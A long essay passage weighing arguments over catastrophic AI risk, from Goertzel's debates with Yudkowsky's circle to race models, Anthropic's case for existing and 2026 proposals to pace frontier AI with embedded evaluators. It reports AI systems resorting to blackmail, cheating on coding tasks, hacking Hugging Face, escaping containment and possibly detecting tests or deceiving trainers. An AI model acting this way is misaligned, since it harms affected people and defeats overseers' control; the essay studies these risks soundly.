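In the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's 2010 post, one commenter made the stronger claim that intelligence beyond a certain level requires empathy, because a mind without it gives up endless gains from cooperation. Other readers asked what a superintelligence would gain from cooperating with humans, and compared our position with that of E. coli bacteria. Economists' answer is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by paying him to type, because it frees her to practise law. But as one reader pointed out, a superintelligence, unlike the lawyer, might be able to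 take the other party apart and build something more useful from the material. It would then gain more from using our atoms than from trading with us.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, returned to the question with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. Goertzel said this may be true, but what is possible in principle hardly matters. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, which holds that intelligence and goals are highly correlated in the actual world. If someone built a superintelligence to calculate the decimals of pi, he expected it to end up pursuing some less idiotic goal. A reader replied that plenty of intelligent humans happily devote themselves to pi. Muehlhauser could not see why a system would judge its final goal stupid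 and change it, since keeping the goal is the best way to achieve it.

One commenter on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's exchange thought that anyone claiming a link between great intelligence and good goals has to supply evidence for it. Another offered some, saying that evolution favours large cooperative systems and seldom produces arbitrary goals. That may well be true of animals that evolved in groups, but it need not be true of a machine that came about in another way.

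Goertzel answered the second premise by arguing that human values are probably "fairly robust", since they have changed a great deal and already take several forms. He was treating fragility as a tendency to drift, whereas Yudkowsky mainly argued that value is hard to specify and that leaving out one part can ruin the rest. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all our values except boredom, which might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Human societies have not faced this problem because children are born with the capacity for boredom, so nobody has to specify it.

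Goertzel partly agreed. In the 2010 post he described human value as nebulous, fuzzy and always shifting, and said people grasp it mostly through experience and empathy. So neither man thought a programmer could simply type human values into a machine, but Goertzel expected to pass them on by interacting with it. His critics doubt that an AGI would come to share its teachers' values, even if it learned what they were.

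On the third premise, he thought a hard takeoff possible but would not put odds on it with any confidence. By 2012 he had written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", though an explosion that took years would not be a hard takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point.

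Others doubted a sudden takeoff for different reasons. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2008 and later published the debate as a book with colleagues. Hanson expected many firms and many small innovations to share the growth, while Yudkowsky thought one project could pull far ahead. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, that he expected teams of humans and computers to surpass humans at any given task before computers did so alone (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He included the task of understanding intelligence, so he thought people would probably have better tools for thinking about AGI before they had to face it.

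None of this rules out a fast final step, like the one in Fermi's reactor. A gradual approach to human-level AGI gives people time to prepare, but it protects them only if they recognise the dangerous level and stop before reaching it.

Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was. He suspected that the probability depended on many features of the system, which researchers would identify over years and decades by experimenting with early AGIs. His uncertainty is honest, but it also means he can't call a disaster unlikely.

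Muehlhauser based his case for expecting harm on Bostrom's argument that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. He inferred that many intelligent systems would adopt these aims, because such systems make plans and the aims are useful in most plans. If the builders added rules against this, he argued, a superhuman system would look for a way round them. Goertzel objected that "a wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all of them. He also thought the inference assumed that something like natural selection would produce AGIs, whereas careful engineers might produce them instead. He said that thinking of a superhuman mind as an optimiser is a bit like a dog thinking of a human as an "eating and mating power".

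The comparison is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions about such a mind, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because an owner still has power over a dog that misunderstands them.

### Why Goertzel thought a proof of safety infeasible

The Institute wanted a proof that an AGI would stay safe, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could supply one. He argued first that a proof about a physical machine has to assume some theory of physics, and physicists revise their theories. He then gave a deliberately outlandish example, in which aliens are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat us. No proof can rule this out, and he asked whether it was really more speculative than the Scary Idea.

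Engineers routinely accept this limitation. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. They had to assume that the hardware worked, but the proof was still useful because it ruled out programming mistakes that testing might have missed. They also had fewer than 10,000 lines of code to check and a precise statement of what the code should do, advantages that the builder of an AGI lacks.

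Goertzel's second reason, and his most persuasive, was that nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety into precise mathematics. Even if somebody proved that a certain kind of AGI would always pursue goal G, they would still have to write down G. Yudkowsky had suggested a way round this called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the machine works out what humanity would want if we knew more and thought better. Goertzel considered it great science fiction and "incredibly infeasible". He had an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, but admitted that it was neither neatly formalised nor guaranteed to succeed.

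Finally, he strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power has to be partly unpredictable. He cited neuroscience and his own design work but had no proof. Even if he was right, a guarantee does not always require prediction. Nobody can predict a top chess program's next move, but its programmers can guarantee that the move will be legal. AGI is harder because, as discussed under the second reason, nobody has written equivalent rules for safe behaviour.

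### Building early systems and studying them

In the absence of a proof of safety, Goertzel proposed looking for evidence by experiment. Researchers would start by building early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers, and would study their ethics as well as their cognition. They would combine the results with conceptual work to try to reach a solid theory of how AGIs think and behave. Humanity would then decide collectively what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would watch over the human race and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong.

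Goertzel thought that refusing to build AGI, or delaying it, would also lead to deaths, because advanced AGI would help cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. He made this point in a retort about "killing my grandma", which he joked about turning into a slogan: "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!" How much risk would be justified to save those lives is a question of arithmetic as well as ethics. The commenter who brought up the Holocaust had equated taking a risk with murder, and Goertzel's retort, though half in jest, made the same mistake by equating a failure to rescue someone with murder.

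A believer in the Scary Idea would fear that Goertzel's programme could go fatally wrong at the first step, because an artificial toddler might improve itself beyond anyone's control. Sixteen years later, that fear looks exaggerated. Millions of people talk every day to AI systems far more capable than anything he could have built in 2010, and researchers have learned much by studying them.

The later steps are harder to defend. Aircraft became safe partly because people learned from crashes. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and the manufacturer redesigned the plane. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that methods practised on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill us.

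Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect such a sharp line between "before" and "after". The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and wrote the essay because critics had told them their work would destroy the world. They argue that many degrees of power lie between a helpless agent and one that can take over the world. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but it could not wipe out humanity either. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same range, and that developers can correct faults along the way. As evidence they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which they say OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and patching them, without finding a general solution to alignment.

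Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a version of this objection by comparing AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. That is fair, but the same point holds for an accountant who would steal only if nobody checked the books. He can have a spotless record for years, and his employers learn nothing from it about what he would do unsupervised. S.K. makes this argument about AI in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong. A system that does not believe it can escape or take over may not bother to try, and the leading systems can probably tell when someone is testing them.

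Gradual progress helps because the first system able to overpower humanity will resemble systems that people have already studied. The closer the resemblance, the more useful the earlier experiments are. But those experiments cannot show how the new system will behave once people can no longer correct it.

In Goertzel's last step, humanity might decide to pause, but near the end of the same post he wrote that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress: "It's just not happening." If he was right, humanity would continue even if the experimental results were bad. The programme is responsible only if somebody can stop it, and he did not say who could.

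### What Goertzel added in 2025

In his essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Goertzel still accepts that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction. He thinks extinction is unlikely partly because AGIs will be our "mind children", whose builders will give them some version of human values and the initial purpose of serving at least some humans. He gave Salamon much the same answer at Rutgers in 2010, when he spoke of raising an AGI in a caring way and integrating it into society.

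Upbringing works on human children, who are born ready for it. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside his baby son. She picked up many household habits but never learned to speak. An AGI might be more or less teachable than Gua, but the success of human parents is weak evidence either way. One sympathetic reader of Goertzel's essay conceded that even a well-raised AGI might become a psychopath, and said the same is true of our children. But a human psychopath lives among billions of people who can restrain him.

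Goertzel also repeats his 2012 claim that intelligence and values go together, now with examples from zoology. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, he writes, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. Octopuses fit this pattern poorly, since they are clever but live mostly alone and sometimes eat one another. Humans, for all their compassion, slaughter tens of billions of animals a year for food, so the correlation would be little comfort if a superintelligence were to us as we are to chickens.

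Goertzel's use of language models is new, since nothing comparable existed in 2010. Developers can influence how these models behave through training, and he takes this as a hint that machines can learn values. In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a model's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it talked that way. Goertzel's evidence that an AGI can learn values also comes from a kind of machine that he does not expect to become one. He says that scaled-up language models will not become AGI, and his team is building a very different system called Hyperon.

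A commenter under the essay takes this scepticism further, giving a 1 per cent chance that any system based on a language model will reach reliable human-level AGI. The commenter agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that neural networks are too hard to align for AGI, but sees no imminent emergency because they expect the companies' method to fail. This is another argument that the danger is overstated, but a precarious one, because it gives no reason to expect safety if the companies succeed.

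In the 2025 essay, Goertzel also argues that decentralised development is safer. He runs SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance, which aim to let many people contribute to AI systems and govern them. If thousands or millions of people with different interests do so, he argues, the resulting AGI is less likely to have the narrow goals of one company or army. He compares this with open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. But when volunteers find a dangerous bug in a program, they can usually fix it before it does much harm. If a single badly made AGI could kill everyone, each additional builder would add another chance of disaster. In 2010 Goertzel worried most about nasty people getting hold of early AGI systems, and wide distribution would make that easier. The AGI Nanny, which he then listed as one option, would also have been extremely centralised.

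Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shares Goertzel's worry about concentrated power. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, says he thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. It quotes him, without giving a date, as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate our whole "information diet". LeCun ranks the dangers here but doesn't give a probability for any of them. Someone could accept his ranking and still think that a 2 per cent chance of extinction is far too high. The disagreement is sharper in practice, because people who fear centralised control want more people building AI, while people who fear one fatal mistake want fewer.

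### Whether anyone can state or test the case for doom

In the first part of their dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed how people at the Institute responded when Goertzel asked for the argument behind the Scary Idea. They would tell him that it was implicit in Yudkowsky's blog and that he would find it if he studied the blog long and hard enough. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book, but Barnett and colleagues say that it relies on parables and does not cleanly lay out its premises. The chapter meant to show that training produces the wrong goals contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no empirical research.

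This is now the weaker of their two complaints. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk and summarises the book's argument chapter by chapter in a few sentences. Each step is clear enough for a reader to dispute.

Barnett and colleagues also raise a more serious objection, that the case cannot be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what superintelligent systems will do, but they say that good behavior by today's systems shows little about those systems' real motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies alone can't show whether he is being generous or plotting to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the suspicion seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

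The comparison is imperfect because developers reward models for seeming friendly, whereas nobody selected the colleague from thousands of candidates for seeming generous. It is therefore reasonable to give a model's good behaviour less weight, but it must still count for something, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance that an AI system does something seriously alarming in a given year is 20 per cent if AI systems have strange hidden drives, and 5 per cent if training works well. An alarming year then multiplies the odds in favour of hidden drives by four, and a quiet year multiplies them by 80/95, or about 0.84. It therefore takes about eight quiet years to cancel one alarming year.

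So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat misbehaviour as strong evidence for their view and good behaviour as weak evidence against it. S.K. adds that no existing model could take over the world or survive without human help, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. But the less today's evidence can count against a theory, the less it can count in its favour. Their confidence then has to come almost entirely from a long chain of reasoning about machines nobody has seen, and such reasoning rarely justifies near-certainty.

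A reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter defended arguments of this kind. The commenter argued that if a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, we have reason to fear that a more capable model will too, whether or not any model has yet. This is right, and it supports taking precautions, but it does not show that the deception will probably happen.

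Another commenter disputed that the Institute deserves credit for predicting how modern AI systems go wrong. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had noticed such failures before the Institute existed. In 1998 two of them trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for moving towards a goal but not penalising it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Yudkowsky therefore deserves somewhat less credit for the prediction, but the example supports his claim that a system learns what its trainers reward, which may differ from what they want.

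As evidence from real systems, the book's online appendix lists six kinds of incident, including models that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". It says these are just what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person.

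S.K. disputes this, citing a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it online, which few humans would do. But whether AI systems are alien matters less than either side suggests. A commenter on the Forum pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous for everyone else. AI systems that inherit human drives may inherit the ones that have led people to seize power and commit genocide.

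Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument against the comparison between training and evolution, writing that "You do get what you train for." Evolution can change only the genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every number in the network directly, so they think it is more like the way a brain learns. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

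One commenter replied that developers can change every number in the system but do not know what to change it to. Instead, they choose a fairly simple measure of success, and an automatic rule adjusts the numbers. S.K. questioned the example about lending, pointing out that people who grow up condemning extramarital sex sometimes have it anyway. So upbringing has a strong but imperfect influence, and it fails most often when temptation is strong. Training with that much influence would be much better than training that bears almost no relation to the system's goals, but it is still not good enough for a system that gets only one chance to betray us.

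Optimists who rely on the record of existing systems must also accept its failures. Eight months after Barnett and colleagues published in November 2025, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, and TVW reports that frontier models have in some cases broken out of containment and hacked real companies. Barnett and colleagues could answer that nobody died and that developers can now fix the fault, which is how iteration is supposed to work. But anyone who counts the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that developers are gaining control should also count these incidents as evidence that they are not gaining it fast enough.

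In his closing remarks in the second part of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel acknowledged that both sides' intuitions were stronger than their arguments. He said the Institute felt sure that AGI would kill everyone but could argue only that it might. He felt sure that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could argue only that this was plausible. He added that in modern democracies, a person needs much less justification to try something than to stop it. A rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, while getting someone else's work banned takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria.

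This accurately describes how most projects begin, but societies reverse the rule for some of them. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and regulators don't have to prove it dangerous to keep it off the market. Goertzel could reply that slow approval of medicines also leads to deaths. Even so, few people want to abolish the tests, and a bad medicine harms only those who take it, whereas the feared harm from artificial general intelligence would reach everyone.

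## The reply that careful people should build it first

Goertzel defends building AGI by saying that catastrophe is unlikely. Many people at the frontier developers can't use that defense because they think the danger is serious. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a reply to Coxon in which Hubinger grants the danger but says he believes Anthropic is "trying its best".

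People in his position usually rely on a counterfactual argument. They say somebody will build AGI anyway, so the world is safer with cautious people in the lead. If the chance of extinction is 15 per cent without a company and 10 per cent with it, the company does good by existing, even though it is taking part in something terribly dangerous.

### Anthropic's reasons for existing

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes this argument more openly than its rivals. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have and calls the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic argues, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to developers who care less about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that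 refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that "building it too fast is reckless".

A company at the frontier of AI development can study the most capable systems. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in very large models, so researchers without such models can't investigate them. Training one costs so much that a laboratory needs investors and customers, which leads people who are frightened of AI to sell it. But a researcher can study a dangerous system without owning it. METR studies models from outside the companies that build them, and with good enough access it could do much of the same work on any company's models.

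Amodei also wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals start to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". The idea has some support. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the safeguards that more dangerous models would need, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable ones. But a successful AI company also shows investors how much money there is in AGI, and they may respond to that more eagerly than to its example on safety.

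The argument also extends to competition with China. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules and norms that govern it. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. How far these aims conflict depends on how much caution slows democracies down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, when America started with about ten times as much computing power as China. It adds that most people who want to stop AI progress altogether want China to stop too. So someone can want America to stay ahead of China without thinking that every American company has to hurry.

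### Rigour, speed and the race model

This dilemma was already under discussion in 2010, when a commenter in the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's post argued that a project with too little rigour would cause disaster, but one with too much would let a less rigorous project finish first. On this view, the right amount of care depends partly on what other projects are doing.

Anthropic's first model shows how this can happen. The company wrote in *Core Views* that it had trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a commercial race. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

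Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the dilemma mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose. A winning team that chose 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

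Unlike altruists, the teams in the model can care about winning themselves, and a number called enmity, *e*, measures how much. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. It doesn't mind which team succeeds safely if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster only if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *L*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *L* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worth more when *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so a leader that chooses a safety level above *L*/*e* will be overtaken.

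With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise the safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

Extra competitors make this worse by narrowing the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the average gap between the best team and the second is a third of that maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners.

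The calculation is uncomfortable for Anthropic because it implies that even a well-intentioned leader has to cut its precautions if a hostile rival is just behind. The second team's enmity, rather than the leader's own, limits how safe the leader can be, because the second team decides whether to overtake. Since a leader can only be as careful as its lead allows, careful people have a reason to want a large lead and to use it for safety once they have it.

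The model has one finish line, whereas the companies release new systems every few months. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety work has made products better. Customers prefer an AI system that follows instructions, for example. Where safety work improves the product, a company can be careful without falling behind.

### When a careful entrant makes things worse

An example with invented figures shows how speeding up the race can cancel out the good a careful company does. Without the company, a careless developer would finish AGI in ten years, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each year sooner that AGI arrives adds 2 percentage points to that risk, because safety researchers have less time. The careful company would have a one in four chance of finishing first, and its AGI would be 12 points less likely to cause a catastrophe, so on average its caution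 lowers the risk by 3 points. But the company also attracts money and talent to the field and makes its rivals hurry. If this brings AGI forward by more than a year and a half, the added risk exceeds the benefit of the company's caution.

If the careful company speeds nobody up, joining cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 27. If it brings AGI forward by a year, the risk is 29 per cent. At eighteen months, the risk is back to 30 per cent, and at three years it is 33 per cent, higher than if the company had stayed out.

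The break-even point equals the company's chance of winning times the reduction in risk if it wins, divided by the risk each lost year adds. Competition may force the company to give up half its extra caution, which would lower the break-even point to nine months. If the company instead sets an example that makes each rival's systems 2 points safer, the break-even point rises to 27 months. People who disagree about Anthropic often disagree about these effects, and nobody has measured them well.

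The value of an extra year matters just as much. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use the time well. If each extra year cut the risk by 6 points instead of 2, the company in the example would do harm once it brought AGI forward by more than six months.

He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. On this view, reaching the present stage sooner did little harm, because time only becomes useful for alignment research once the models are worth studying. That may excuse Anthropic's early years, but it makes speeding up now much harder to defend.

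### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

The founders of several leading AI companies have used the argument in turn, and each new company has added a competitor to the race its founders hoped to make safer. Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two helped found OpenAI that year. Some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust it and founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk started xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative.

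Honest people can fall into this pattern. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten groups each estimate the risk of some project, all make honest errors, and any one can go ahead alone. The group most likely to act is the one whose errors make the project look safest. So a group that is willing to go ahead when equally well-informed groups refuse should suspect its own estimate.

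A defender can answer that some company must be more careful than the others, even if all of them claim to be. That is right, and outsiders can look for evidence of which company it is, but the argument then gives the other companies a reason to stop. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, where it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. No frontier developer has publicly concluded that a rival is more careful and stopped competing.

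Critics also say that "someone else would do it" excuses far too much. The captain of a slave ship in 1780 could have said, perhaps correctly, that another captain would carry the same people if he refused, but we don't think this excused him. Anthropic makes a better claim than the captain's, that its presence in the race makes things go better and not merely no worse. But a captain who fed his captives well could have claimed that too. To justify the voyage, he would also have had to show that his trade did nothing to keep slavery going and that he could do more good on board than by campaigning to abolish it, and Anthropic has to meet similar demands.

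A belief about rivals can also go out of date. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost all of his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb. They had money, momentum and a fascinating problem, which were enough to keep them there without the original reason for hurrying.

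Something similar could happen to a company. One commenter in the 2010 thread pointed to corporations that seek money without creating anything of value, and asked how people who can't stop those would control a machine smarter than themselves. A careful AI company still has shareholders to satisfy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

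### Whether to work at a frontier developer

The same argument comes up when one person decides whether to take a job. In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will do the research with more zeal. Someone who looks only at consequences will tell George to take it. Williams thought this ignored an important fact, that George would be giving his working life to a project he detests.

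Carlsmith made a similar choice when he joined Anthropic to help shape Claude's character, despite grave concerns. In a 2025 essay on the decision, he wrote that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in the disaster. He did not think any private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, or that anyone had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. But if Anthropic will build Claude regardless, a careful person can do some good by helping it to have better values.

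Carlsmith's case differs from George's because George would be making weapons more slowly, while Carlsmith is trying to make an AI system safer. Someone who trains larger models at Anthropic is closer to George. She may say that she does no harm, because an equally good engineer would replace her. But it is inconsistent to treat people at these companies as replaceable only when adding up the harm they do. If they are so easy to replace, the world will usually also lose very little when a safety researcher refuses a job there.

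Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued in 2024 that even taking a safety job can be a mistake. He asked 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, to stop advertising any jobs at OpenAI, because the company had broken promises to its safety staff and made departing employees agree to stay silent. He thought people who joined such a company hoping to influence it should expect it to influence them instead. The charity replied that some safety and security jobs there could still do a lot of good, and kept listing them.

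Arnold's objection concerns a particular company, and a person can check for the warning signs before accepting an offer. The motivated reasoning that Zarkesh noticed in himself only after leaving Anthropic is harder to guard against, because salary, shares and friendships make it harder to notice when the original reason for staying has gone. Intelligence did not protect Rotblat's colleagues from this. Before starting, a new employee can at least write down what would make her leave and give the list to a friend who does not work there.

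### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

If every company would like to be more careful but fears being overtaken, the natural answer is to agree on a slower pace, as Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by employees that July, had already said that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do if it were more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

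His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

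Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The next day he added that the companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that he connected the essay with his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

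Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the dangers Amodei described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and AI systems speed up research inside the companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

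David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, replied that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to step in, Business Today reports. The race model partly supports him. A leader that slows down too much lets someone less careful win, but a leader with a real lead can give up some of it. Karpf, writing that month, thought Anthropic was winning. If so, the same argument that justifies Anthropic's being in front also requires it to give up part of its lead for safety now. Its delay of a large training run, which Zarkesh praised, counts in its favour here.

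The Cyprus Mail reported that Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly. He was vulnerable to this accusation because he wanted both an agreement with China and a continued American lead.

### What came of the proposals by December

The companies made the most progress on the first step. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing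 what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce gives its team six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

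This was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit any, but said the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

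Karpf had predicted trouble with any voluntary scheme. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk do will eventually apply for their jobs. Money can also compromise an evaluator in other ways. A group of evaluators had urged in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they do other significant business. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it while the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

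The right to publish is a partial safeguard. Apollo can say publicly what OpenAI did not let it see, so a company that hides too much will at least look as if it is hiding something. But in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research had warned that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The public could learn from a good report that a company is going too fast, and the company might still not slow down.

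On the second step, the main companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September that commits them to outside auditors. Auditors are only a way to check compliance with a limit on the rate of progress, and the companies still have to agree on that limit.

Before Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic had invited METR to study its rate of progress, and METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with great uncertainty.

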